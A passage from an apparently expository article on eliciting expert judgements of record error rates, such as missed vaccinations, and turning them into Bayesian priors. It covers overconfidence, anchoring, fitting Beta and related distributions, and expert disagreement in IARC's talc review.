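The largest collection of expert ranges with known answers comes from studies using Roger Cooke's classical method. Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, describe 49 such studies, with 526 experts and 6,761 forecasts. Each expert gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every quantity. If the percentiles are right, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and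 without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three-quarters of the experts depart from this pattern enough to fail a statistical test at the 5% level. This is more striking because most experts answered only ten or so questions, and a test on so few detects only large errors. Experts can fail because their best guesses are too high or too low, as well as because their ranges are too narrow.

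These data do not support a single correction factor. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 of the 90% ranges in an earlier version of Cooke's collection and found that overconfidence differed significantly across studies, experts and questions.

One explanation is that people think about how much a quantity varies but leave out the chance that they are wrong about its typical value. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones. People knew they were unsure where the real distribution lay, but did not know how to include this doubt in their answers. A coordinator might recall that the number of outside vaccinations hardly changes from month to month and estimate that her records miss 6% to 8% of vaccinations. They could still be missing twice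 that share every month.

A record manager has little chance to find out how often her records are wrong. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, draws on work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent and detailed feedback on their error rates. Expert bridge players get this feedback after every hand. Even after 20 years in the job, a record manager hears about a missed vaccination only if the patient happens to mention it.

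### Do better questions or training help?

People are less overconfident when asked for each end of a range separately. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, compared two requests that should give the same answer. One asks for a range that is 80% certain to contain the truth, and the other asks separately for a low value and a high value, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separately chosen ends 57%, still far below 80%. Part of the problem is that people are inconsistent in how wide they make their ranges, but the main cause, according to Soll and Klayman's abstract, is that the ranges are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

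The best evidence for asking the nurse how sure she is of the range she has given comes from three studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues. Two were with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one was with 34 ecologists and biologists. In the last two studies, people who also stated their confidence were less overconfident than people who gave only a low, a high and a best value. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

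*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) tested the common advice to ask for the extremes before the best guess, which is meant to stop people from settling on one number too early. Across three experiments, giving the range first made no significant difference to the accuracy of the best guess in eight of nine tests, and the ranges were no better calibrated. The order takes no extra effort, so a sheet that already uses it doesn't need to change, but it can't be relied on to widen the answers.

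In a dissertation on this bias, Haran divided the whole scale into intervals and asked people for the probability of each, much as the chips-in-bins format does. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. For an error rate, the bins would need to be narrow near zero, where most plausible values lie.

Training has a small effect. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely it was that various statements were true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. In some sessions, a random half of the officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Friedman scored everyone by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better and answering "50%" to everything earns 0.250.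 The officials who had read the warning averaged 0.274 and the others 0.291, so even the warned officials would have done better by answering 50% every time. The statements were all true-or-false, and a warning may work differently when people give ranges.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students each make 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced the students' overconfidence. Clinic staff could spare half an hour, but when they estimate an error rate, they don't get weekly results to learn from.

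Practice questions with known answers can supply some of that feedback, but one question is little evidence of how well a person's ranges are calibrated. On ten questions, someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has a 93% chance of capturing at least eight of the answers, compared with about 5% for someone whose ranges contain the truth only half the time.

The analyst can also widen experts' ranges to allow for overconfidence. Suppose the nurse from the question sheet is 80% sure that between 10 and 45 of every 100 patients with no registry file were vaccinated, with a best guess of 25. If she is as overconfident as the epidemiologists and ecologists, and errors follow a bell curve, each end of her range should be about 1.3 times as far from her best guess, which gives 6 to 51. The clinic's hidden-positive rate then runs from 4.7% to 10.1%, instead of 5.2% to 9.4%. If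 she is as overconfident as McKenzie's experts, the factor is 2.8 and the rate runs from 4% to almost 14%. However badly she judges, the rate must lie between 4% and 16%, because the registry confirms 4% and leaves only another 12% in doubt.

### The number already on the page

People who see a number before they estimate tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated it. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

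Numbers in a clinic's briefing sheet are more relevant than a number spun on a wheel and shouldn't be ignored. The registry's 4% is a real minimum for the hidden-positive rate, so the nurse should use it. But she may treat it as a starting point, add a little and stop at 5%, even though a minimum doesn't show how far above it the true rate lies.

Practice questions create another anchor. The nurse gave her best guess of 25 just after learning that the Ontario answer was 23. She may have had good reasons, but nobody can tell, because the Ontario figure covers everyone without a recorded shot and she is judging a much narrower group. A better sheet would put two practice questions with very different answers before the real one. The second could come from the nursing homes whose staff checked charts and registries by hand, where under 2% of residents had a booster that appeared only in the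 registry. Reversing the two questions for half the respondents would show whether the last number they saw affected their answers.

Experts also anchor on each other's answers, and Kuhnert and colleagues describe how groups tend to settle around whatever estimate comes first. In the Australian guard dog programme, two assessors who had worked closely together for a long time gave similar scores. Kuhnert and colleagues could not tell whether long practice had made both of them accurate or something else explained the similarity. The same problem arises with two coordinators who share an office, and having each answer privately first only partly solves it.

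A more thorough remedy is to avoid asking for a number at all. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, a computer program has people choose between values and works out which range is consistent with their choices. In four experiments on perception, general knowledge and forecasting, the method greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses than eight methods that asked for values directly. A facilitator could imitate it by asking whether the rate is closer to 5% or 20%, then moving to another pair. The first pair should vary from person to person, because the values offered may themselves act as anchors.

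### The right number for the wrong group

The clinic's records miss 49 vaccinated people, who make up 14% of its vaccinated patients and 7% of its patients with no recorded vaccination. A manager can easily give one percentage when asked for the other, because both questions involve vaccinated people, missing records and a share.

Doctors make the same mistake with tests. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of the cancers, and 10% of women without cancer also test positive. Asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, many doctors give an answer close to 80%, which is the share of women with cancer who test positive. The right answer is about 7.5%. Falconer and colleagues describe the general error as focusing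 on how well a case fits a category and ignoring how common the category is.

Half of the doctors' problems stated the same facts as counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the other 990, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer. Across the four problems, the doctors found the right answer 10% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts.

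Training people to use counts can do more. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), Gigerenzer and colleagues report that 160 gynaecologists chose among four answers to a similar mammogram question. Only 21% picked the right one, slightly fewer than if they had guessed. After a training session that taught them to translate percentages into counts, 87% did. They were tested right after the session, and both studies gave the doctors every number they needed. A clinic coordinator has to supply the numbers herself, so counts can prevent the swap but cannot make her estimate accurate.

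Whether the swap makes a correction too large or too small depends on how many people are vaccinated, because

hidden-positive rate = share of vaccinated people missed × true vaccinated share ÷ share recorded as unvaccinated

In Ontario, a respondent who made the swap would answer 52% instead of 19% for people under 65, and 27% instead of 42% for older people.

A simple check is to ask for both rates, well apart on the sheet, and compare the numbers of patients they imply. Suppose the manager answers 14 in 100 to both questions. If 14% of the 700 patients recorded as unvaccinated were in fact vaccinated, the records missed 98 vaccinated patients. But if the records missed 14% of all vaccinated patients, the 300 recorded as vaccinated are the other 86%, so the total is about 349 and the records missed only 49. The two answers can't both be right, so the facilitator can show her both counts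 and ask which better fits her clinic. Nobody seems to have tested whether this catches the swap in practice.

### Memorable errors, round numbers and rates near zero

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women and asked whether each list held more men or more women. People wrongly chose the sex whose names were more famous, because they remembered those names better.

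Missed vaccinations are unusual errors because staff typically have nothing to remember. A nurse remembers the patient who produced a pharmacy receipt, but not the patients who never mentioned their shots. Staff therefore probably underestimate the rate at clinics where nobody asks about outside vaccinations. A coordinator who spent last month correcting 30 charts for an audit may instead overestimate it. Before asking for a number, the facilitator can have staff list every place where their patients could have been vaccinated, such as employers, pharmacies and clinics in another state. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has measured its effect on the rates staff give.

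Rounding is a less obvious problem. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) reports that when surveys ask Americans for the chance of events such as losing a job, most answers are multiples of 5%, except near 0 and 100%, where people use single percentage points. Researchers also use round numbers, as in the veterans' trial, which used 25%, 50% and 66% for the fraction of undocumented patients who had been vaccinated.

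When an error rate is small, rounding it can matter more than disputes about the model. In the two-clinic example, hidden-positive rates of 7% and 2% gave a true odds ratio of 1.17. If staff at the first clinic round 7% down to 5%, the calculated odds ratio becomes 1.10, and if they round up to 10%, it becomes 1.28. Asking "how many in every 1,000?" makes 70 as natural an answer as 50 or 100. A facilitator can also ask whether "5%" means 5% or "somewhere between 3% and 8%".

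Another reason rates near zero are hard to state is that people's estimates drift towards the middle of the scale. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) uses an exercise in which six fisheries experts estimated the size of various fish stocks as a share of their unfished size. The experts overestimated the low shares and underestimated the high ones. The more experienced experts were better calibrated and understood uncertainty better.

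A question about food safety came closer to estimating a rare record error. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200, or 1.8%, but the experts' medians averaged 533, or 4.7%. An analyst who simply averages people's best guesses of a rare rate can therefore be far off. The typical expert did not necessarily guess too high, because a few very large guesses can pull up an average, and combining the experts' whole distributions gave a median close to 200.

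This would matter most for specificity. In Ontario, 1.5% of unvaccinated people had a vaccination on record. If the same were true at the clinic with 300 recorded vaccinations, and its records caught 86% of real ones, about 337 of its 1,000 patients would be vaccinated. If staff stated 5% instead of 1.5%, a difference they might well regard as trivial, the corrected number would fall to 309.

An analyst can correct for such habits when people have a record of past estimates. Perälä and colleagues used earlier estimates with known answers to model how each expert's error changed with the true value, and the corrected estimates were better than the raw ones. Falconer and colleagues point out that the technique is impossible without such a record. Clinic staff don't have one, and a handful of practice questions is too few to model each person's errors this way.

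### Judging one's own site

The spreadsheet paper comes closest to testing how well people judge their own work. It describes two experiments on whether developers are overconfident about the accuracy of their spreadsheets. The second tried to reduce both the overconfidence and the errors, with modest success. The paper also cites earlier research in which experts who were wrong often blamed something other than themselves. A record manager might similarly blame a missed vaccination on a careless pharmacy.

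*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), which considers how organisations should decide whether to give their experts AI advice, warns against asking experts how often they will be wrong because it predicts that they will overstate their accuracy. The prediction draws on research on overconfidence and the paper did not test it, but it applies directly to a manager's view of how accurate the clinic's records are. The paper adds that hindsight also distorts such judgements. In a malpractice suit over a missed cancer, the defence argued that radiologists could find the tumour on the original image only because they already knew where it was. Similarly, a coordinator who looks back at a known record error may think that the clinic would normally have caught it.

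Pride in their records leads clinic staff to state a lower error rate, but those who know about the trial can also have a reason to state a higher one. At a clinic that received training in talking about vaccines, staff who believe in the training state a higher rate because every vaccination missing from the records there makes the training look more effective. The two biases might cancel out, but nobody could verify this from the answers.

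Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, predicted what the judge would award, and then negotiated a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. When they learned their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than the defendants, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap between the predictions was less than half as large, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups read the same facts, so the difference came from knowing their side while they read.

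For a trial, the equivalent is to collect the estimates before staff know their site's arm. This is rarely possible when the intervention is staff training, because staff know whether they were trained. They can still give their estimates before anyone analyses the outcomes, and someone outside the trial can answer the same questions about the same site. A large difference between the two sets of answers should be discussed before either is used as a prior.

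The direct evidence on whether knowing a trial's results biases people's answers is weak. In the aneurysm trial IMPROVE, people who had read the published results answered much like those who had not. But the two groups had only 15 and 11 members, and their best guesses about outcomes after open surgery varied so widely that the averages would have had to differ by about 13 points out of 100 to stand out from chance, so the comparison could have missed a considerable bias.

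## How does a stated range become a probability distribution?

A statistical model needs a curve that gives a probability to every possible error rate, so it cannot use an answer such as "probably 5%, perhaps as much as 15%". Staff have supplied only three or four points on that curve. Many curves pass through or near those points, so the analyst's choice of curve adds assumptions that the staff never stated.

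### A prior as a pile of imaginary records

The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, a and b, set the curve's shape. Its height at a rate x is proportional to x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1), and its mean is a ÷ (a + b). If both parameters are above 1, its peak, or mode, is at (a − 1) ÷ (a + b − 2).

The parameters can also be read as counts of wrong and correct records. Beta(7, 93) carries about as much information as checking 100 records and finding 7 wrong, and it puts 95% of its probability between roughly 3% and 13%. Beta(70, 930) has the same mean but carries about as much information as 1,000 records, so its 95% range is only about 5.5% to 8.7%. If somebody then checks 50 real charts and finds 6 errors, Beta(7, 93) becomes Beta(13, 137), because the 6 errors are added to the first parameter and the 44 correct charts to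 the second.

The quickest way to test whether a prior is believable is to work out how many checked records it is equivalent to. In the veterans' trial, Kaplan and colleagues put the 5th and 95th percentiles one percentage point below and above the most likely rate. For a system with a most likely rate of 9.1%, that prior carries as much information as checking about 2,200 records, although nobody had checked any of the undocumented patients.

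When a real validation sample exists, the analyst can compare its size with the number of records the prior is equivalent to. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Refining Hypertension Surveillance to Account for Potentially Misclassified Cases*, derived priors from the charts of 1,565 patients in Alberta. Their prior for sensitivity in people aged 65 and over was Beta(152.1, 10.7), equivalent to about 163 records, which is a sensible match for the 179 charts they had of older people with hypertension. For adults of all ages, the prior is equivalent to 530 records, but they had only 396 charts, so it represents more evidence than they had collected.

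The nurse's range from the question sheet carries much less information. She was 80% sure that between 10 and 45 of every 100 patients with no registry file had been vaccinated. Treating that range as a centre and a width gives about Beta(2.7, 7.0), which is equivalent to about ten records. Widening the range to between 6 and 51 to allow for overconfidence reduces the equivalent to about six records. Telephoning 50 of those patients would give the clinic far more information than her estimate does.

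### Centre and width

Converting a range by its centre and width needs no software. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal used this method in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (1995) to analyse a survey of 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal, who were tested for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. Stool examination was positive in 24.7% of them and a blood test in 77.2%, and neither test was reliable enough to establish the prevalence. A panel at McGill University's tropical disease centre agreed on 95% ranges for the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

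For the sensitivity of stool examination the range was 5% to 45%. The steps are:

1. The centre of the range becomes the mean, 0.25.
2. A 95% range spans about four standard deviations, so a quarter of its width becomes the standard deviation, 0.10.
3. The imaginary sample is a + b = mean × (1 − mean) ÷ standard deviation² − 1 = 0.1875 ÷ 0.01 − 1 = 17.75.
4. Then a = 0.25 × 17.75 = 4.44, and b is the remaining 13.31.

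The fitted curve doesn't quite reproduce the panel's range. According to Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy with online calculators, 95% of Beta(4.44, 13.31) lies between 8.4% and 46.9%, and its peak is at 21.8%. The curve therefore makes 5% less plausible than the panel said, though hardly enough to matter.

A computer can instead find the Beta distribution whose percentiles match the two ends of the range exactly. Joseph and colleagues report that the two approaches usually give very similar priors. For a 95% range of 60% to 90%, a function on McGill University's website gives Beta(22.04, 6.67), while the centre-and-width method gives Beta(24.3, 8.1). These priors carry about as much weight as 29 and 32 records, respectively.

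The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. The panel's range for the specificity of the blood test was 35% to 100%, which should give about Beta(4.9, 2.4). Joseph and colleagues print Beta(4.1, 1.76), the result for a range of 35% to 105%.

The width of the stated range can change the results considerably. When Joseph and colleagues combined both tests, the 95% credible interval for the share of refugees infected was 52% to 91%. When they made every prior range ten points wider, the lower end fell to 41%, and when they made every range ten points narrower, the interval became 58% to 94%. With the blood test alone, the interval was 23% to 99%, but fixing the test's sensitivity at exactly 80% and its specificity at exactly 70% narrowed it to 78% to 99%.

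The centre-and-width method ignores the best guess, which is a serious weakness for small error rates. If staff say that a rate is probably 5% and lies between 3% and 15%, the centre is 9%, nearly twice their best guess.

### The most likely value and one percentile

BetaBuster, a program by Wes Johnson and Chun-Lung Su, fits a beta distribution to an expert's most likely value and one statement of confidence, such as "I'm 95% sure it is below 15%". The most likely value determines b for any given a, so the program searches for the pair that satisfies the statement.

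Firestone, in *An R version of Wes Johnson and Chun-Lung Su's Betabuster*, gives the example of a test whose sensitivity is most likely 90% and, with 80% confidence, above 75%. These values give a Beta(9.875, 1.986) prior. Firestone treats it as equivalent to about 9 successes in 10 trials, counting a − 1 successes in a + b − 2 trials. Joseph and colleagues would count a + b trials, or about 12. Firestone's count is lower by two because it starts from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which the other method counts as two trials. The difference matters only for weak priors.

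The stated confidence strongly affects the prior. For the same most likely value of 90% and lower bound of 75%, but with 95% confidence instead of 80%, Ausvet's calculator gives Beta(22.99, 3.44), which carries the weight of about 26 records instead of 12. The analyst therefore needs a numerical confidence level from the expert, because "pretty sure" is not enough to fit a distribution.

The method has three traps.

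- **Impossible answers.** Kahle, Stamey and colleagues, in *Facilitated Prior Elicitation with the Wolfram CDF*, point out that no Beta has its peak at 80% and its 90th percentile at 92%. A Beta with that peak never puts as much as 10% of its probability above 92%.
- **Two solutions.** If the peak is at 35% and the 31st percentile at 30%, two different curves fit. One of them is almost flat.
- **Software limits.** Suppose a specificity is most likely 100% and, with 97.5% confidence, above 99%. The answer is Beta(367, 1), but by default Firestone's function does not let a exceed 100. It then returns Beta(100, 1) with a warning, and that curve is only 63% sure that specificity is above 99%.

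The fitted distribution can also be wrong on the side where the team gave no percentile. Ausvet's *Estimation of alpha and beta parameters for prior Beta distributions* suggests asking for the 95th percentile when the most likely value is below 0.5 and the 5th when it is above, because the long tail is on that side. A team that gives 5% as the most likely rate and is 95% confident that the rate is below 15% gets about Beta(2.9, 36.7). This distribution puts 13% of the probability below 3%, which the team may consider far too much.

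The same choice arose with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's 2025 review of talc, for which three experts estimated how accurately women in ovarian cancer studies report talc use. The *R code for derivation of priors from expert guesses*, written to reuse their answers, averages them and passes only the best guess and the lower limit to BetaBuster. For the sensitivity of reports from women with cancer, the averaged best guess was 87%, with limits of 81% and 93%. The fitted curve runs from 81% to about 91%, short of the experts' upper limit.

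### A Beta with its ends cut off

Kaplan and colleagues use all the answers at once. In their example, the hidden-positive rate is most likely 5%, its 5th and 95th percentiles are 3% and 15%, and the team rules out anything below 2% or above 20%. They use a truncated Beta distribution, which is a Beta distribution cut off at 2% and 20% and rescaled so that its total probability is 1.

They name the two parameters γ and λ. Cutting off the ends does not move the peak, so

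(γ − 1) ÷ (γ + λ − 2) = 0.05

Multiplying out gives 20γ − 20 = γ + λ − 2, so λ = 19γ − 18. This leaves one free parameter, which can't in general match both of the percentiles the team gave. With γ = 3, about 8% of the probability lies below 3% and 4% above 15%. With γ = 5, the shares are 7% and 0.4%. The upper tail shrinks quickly as γ grows while the lower one hardly changes, so no value of γ leaves 5% on each side.

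The equation Kaplan and colleagues give for choosing γ cannot be right. It sets the probability above the 95th percentile minus the probability below the 5th equal to 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. But each tail should hold 5%, so the difference should be 0. The workable condition, and probably the intended one, is that the probability between the two percentiles equals 0.90. This gives γ of about 3.7 and λ of about 52, with 8% of the probability below 3% and 2% above 15%.

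The team said there was a one in twenty chance of a rate above 15%. The fitted curve gives a chance of about one in fifty-five, and its 95th percentile is just under 13%. People's ranges are usually too narrow already, so the fit shrinks an upper tail that should probably be wider.

### Other shapes for the same answers

Analysts use the Beta distribution for convenience, but several other shapes are common. A uniform distribution treats every rate between two limits as equally likely. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the lower limit to the best guess, then falls in a straight line to the upper limit. A trapezoidal distribution has a flat top, which suits experts who can only say "somewhere between 4% and 8%". A logit-normal distribution assumes that the log odds of the rate are normally distributed. To fit one, the analyst converts both percentiles to log odds, takes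 the midpoint as the mean, and divides the distance between them by 3.29 for a 90% range, or 3.92 for a 95% range, to get the standard deviation.

The table applies several of these shapes to the team's answers. The last column shows how many of the clinic's 700 patients recorded as unvaccinated would actually be vaccinated, on average, under each shape.

| Shape | Chance below 3% | Chance above 15% | Most likely | Mean | Hidden vaccinations |
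|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Beta, as above | 8% | 2% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 47 |
| Beta from best guess and 95th percentile | 13% | 5% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 51 |
| Logit-normal from both percentiles | 5% | 5% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 54 |
| Beta from both percentiles | 5% | 5% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 57 |
| Triangular from 2% to 20%, peak at 5% | 2% | 9% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 63 |
| Uniform from 2% to 20% | 6% | 28% | none | 11.0% | 77 |

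The logit-normal fits the team's estimates most closely. It matches both percentiles and peaks at 5.4%, because it has a longer upper tail than a Beta with the same percentiles. It is worth trying first when the rate is small and its distribution has a long upper tail.

Shape matters little if the curves agree on the percentiles. Suppose the other clinic in the two-clinic example has a hidden-positive rate of exactly 2%. Using the mean rates in the table, the corrected odds ratio is 1.20 with the logit-normal and 1.21 with the Beta fitted to both percentiles. It is 1.16 with the truncated Beta, 1.25 with the triangular distribution and 1.32 with the uniform one. These last shapes depend heavily on the limits of 2% and 20%, which staff are least able to judge. Replacing the triangle's peak with a flat top from 4% to 8% leaves its mean at 9.0%, because the distant upper limit largely determines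 it.

The shape also matters if the conclusion depends on a tail, such as the chance that one site's rate exceeds 15%. Under the uniform distribution, this is more than five times as likely as under the two curves that match the percentiles. The uniform distribution also drops abruptly to zero at its edges. Speybroeck and colleagues gave a test's sensitivity a uniform prior from 70% to 90%, which made 71% as plausible as 80% but 69% impossible, a belief few experts hold.

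Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, used a logit-normal prior for a hidden-positive rate. In data from a study of sudden infant death, this was the share of mothers reporting no antibiotic use in pregnancy who had taken antibiotics. For the comparison group, Greenland judged that the share was probably near 10%, with 95% probability between 5% and 20%. The paper equates this prior with 25 imaginary trials, each with an even chance of success. At a rate of 10%, the same precision takes about 70 records.

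### Why hard limits are risky

If a prior gives a value zero probability, no data can change that, because Bayesian updating multiplies each value's prior probability by how well that value explains the data. Suppose a study adopts the prior that ends at 20%, and a later check of 400 charts of patients recorded as unvaccinated finds that 120 of them, or 30%, had been vaccinated. The same Beta distribution without the cutoff would move to a mean of 27%, but the cutoff leaves nearly all the probability between 18.5% and 20%, which makes the result look very precise.

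According to Greenland, narrow limits on a misclassification rate may exclude plausible and perhaps correct values, while limits wide enough to be safe may leave the analyst with almost no information. Either way, the limits ignore differences in plausibility within the range. The most extreme case is fixing the rate at a single value, which *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to Bayesian sensitivity analysis, describes as a common approach. A conventional analysis does this implicitly by setting the error rate to zero, a prior that Greenland says nobody holds.

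Even limits that look harmless can exclude the true value. *Vaccine efficacy for binary post-infection outcomes under misclassification without monotonicity* (2022) rescales a Beta distribution to the interval from 0.5 to 1 rather than truncating it. For the sensitivity of an infection test, it draws a value from Beta(4, 2), halves it and adds 0.5. The resulting density falls smoothly to zero at both ends, but it still rules out any sensitivity below 50%. Yang, Lin and Chu (2021) allow similar limits on a logit-normal prior in *BayesSenMC*, a software package for correcting odds ratios, and suggest a lower limit of 0.5 for a diagnosis that is better than chance.

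That suggestion is too strict for records with few false positives. Ontario's billing records found only 48% of vaccinated people under 65 but were still informative, because they almost never listed an unvaccinated person as vaccinated. Stool examination for *Strongyloides* is similar, and the McGill panel's entire range for its sensitivity was below 50%. Yang and colleagues themselves had to use limits of 0 and 1 in their example, because sensitivities in their 55 source studies ranged from 0% to 100%.

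Some limits come from counts, such as the 4% and 16% that the registry figures set for the clinic's hidden-positive rate. The analyst can keep the rate within these limits without truncating a distribution, by giving the nurse's fraction its own Beta distribution and calculating the rate as 4% + fraction × 12%. But the upper limit assumes that patients with no dose in their registry file received none. If some of them had their shots in another state, the rate could exceed 16%. The analyst could allow for this by adding a small error rate for the 588 patients with such files.

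When a limit is only a judgement, the analyst can treat it as the 1st or 99th percentile of the distribution. The probability density beyond the limit is then very low but never zero.

### Showing the curve to the person who gave the numbers

The fitted curve implies things the expert never said, so someone should check them with her before the analysis. MATCH, a web tool that runs routines from the SHELF software, makes this quick by drawing the curve at once and reporting any percentile as the user moves a slider. Kahle and colleagues built a similar tool for the best guess and one percentile, with an extra slider that changes how many imaginary records the prior is equivalent to. They warn that first-time users can find MATCH surprisingly difficult, so a facilitator should probably operate it.

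Converting rates into numbers of patients can help a team check a whole curve as well as a single answer. Kaplan and colleagues plot their example prior as the number of misclassified patients among 5,653 recorded as unvaccinated. The most likely rate of 5% is about 283 people, and the team's 95th percentile of 15% is 848. A facilitator could say, "The curve gives only a one in twenty chance of more than 720 patients, but you said 848. Which is closer to what you think?" The analyst needs another shape if the team prefers 848, but can keep the fit if the team decides that 720 is reasonable.

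When an expert gives only a most likely value and an upper limit, the analyst should also ask her about the lower tail of the fitted distribution. Suppose she says that a test's sensitivity is most likely 75%, and that she is 95% certain it is below 90%. These answers give a Beta(7.39, 3.13) distribution. Ausvet's *Estimation of Beta probability distributions for specified alpha and beta parameters* shows that its 2.5th percentile is 41%. The distribution therefore allows for the test missing more than half of infections, which the expert may not have considered. If she rejects that possibility, the analyst should ask her for a lower percentile as well.

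A useful last step is to check whether the expert's experience justifies the weight her range will carry, by asking, "This answer counts as much as checking 40 charts. Have you seen anything like that many?" An expert who based her estimate on three conversations with patients may want to widen the range.

Comparing the fitted distribution with the stated range also catches plain mistakes. Krolewiecki, Koukounari and colleagues (2018), in *Transrenal DNA-based diagnosis of Strongyloides stercoralis (Grassi, 1879) infection*, cite the method of Joseph and colleagues for their priors. For the sensitivity of a blood test, they assumed a range of 81% to 88% with a mean of 84.5%. The method gives about Beta(360, 66), but they print Beta(45.7, 15.1), which has a mean of 75% and puts only about 14% of its probability above 81%. Either the printed parameters are wrong, or the model used a prior that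 contradicts the stated range. Krolewiecki and colleagues varied their priors by 10% and found no substantial change in the results, but such a test starts from the parameters as entered, so it can't detect a mismatch with the range.

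## What happens when the experts disagree?

When several experts estimate the same error rate, their ranges may not overlap, and the analyst has to decide how to handle the disagreement. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) faced this in its talc review. *Talc and Acrylonitrile* (2025) prints three experts' answers next to the results they lead to, so readers can trace how the disagreement affected the conclusion.

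### Why the review doubted women's recall

Epidemiologists have long studied whether women who use talcum powder on the genital area are more likely to get ovarian cancer. In cohort studies, researchers ask women about powder use and then record who develops the cancer. In case–control studies, they ask women who already have the cancer (cases) and women who do not (controls) about past use. In IARC's analysis, the combined relative risk (the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users) was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.17) in the four cohort studies and 1.24 (1.15 to 1.33) in the 11 case–control studies.

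Memory could explain the gap, because a woman with cancer has a reason to search her past for causes and may report powder use that a healthy woman would forget. IARC notes that news reports of court cases about talc and ovarian cancer since 2009 may have made this worse. Goodman, Espira and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative recall bias analysis of the talc and ovarian cancer association*, cite a study of African American women in which the odds ratio was 1.19 for those interviewed before 2014, when two lawsuits drew wide publicity, and 2.91 for those interviewed later. But publicity can't be the whole explanation, because the largest case–control study, in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, finished recruiting in 2008 and still found an odds ratio of 1.33.

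IARC's working group found no study that had checked women's answers against an outside source, so it asked its own members to estimate the error rates. They were mainly exposure scientists and epidemiologists who had studied genital talc use.

### Four rounds and three constraints

The group met in Lyon in June 2024. The organisers first explained to the experts what a bias analysis is for. Each expert then gave a best guess and a 95% range for sensitivity and specificity in cohort studies, with separate answers for cases and controls in case–control studies. The experts compared their numbers and agreed on a range of plausible values for each quantity, after which they could revise their own answers.

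They also agreed on three constraints:

- Cases report true use at least as completely as controls, so their sensitivity is at least as high.
- Cases report false use at least as often as controls, so their specificity is no higher.
- Neither difference exceeds 10 percentage points.

Three experts provided personal estimates. All figures in the table are percentages, with the 95% range in brackets.

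| Quantity | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Agreed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort studies, sensitivity | 90 (85–95) | 80 (75–85) | 80 (75–85) | 80–95 |
| Cohort studies, specificity | 90 (85–95) | 90 (85–95) | 80 (78–82) | 80–94 |
| Cases, sensitivity | 96 (94–98) | 75 (65–85) | 90 (85–95) | 80–95 |
| Cases, specificity | 85 (80–90) | 90 (85–95) | 85 (80–90) | 75–90 |
| Controls, sensitivity | 90 (85–95) | 65 (60–70) | 80 (75–85) | 80–95 |
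| Controls, specificity | 90 (85–95) | 90 (85–95) | 90 (85–95) | 80–94 |

Expert 1 is 95% sure that the sensitivity of controls' answers lies between 85% and 95%, while Expert 2 is 95% sure that it lies between 60% and 70%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one expert is wrong. The experts also seem to have set the widths of their ranges more by habit than from knowledge, because 15 of the 18 extend exactly five points either side of the best guess. As a prior, Expert 2's range for controls has about as much weight as data from checking 350 women's answers, although nobody had checked any answers.

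The agreed ranges did not settle the disagreement. The range for sensitivity among controls starts at 80%, which excludes every value Expert 2 considered likely. The range for sensitivity among cases ends at 95%, just below Expert 1's best guess. It is unclear whether the experts gave their individual estimates before or after the discussion. If they gave them afterward, Expert 2 accepted a group range that contradicted their own.

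### Similar results from different answers

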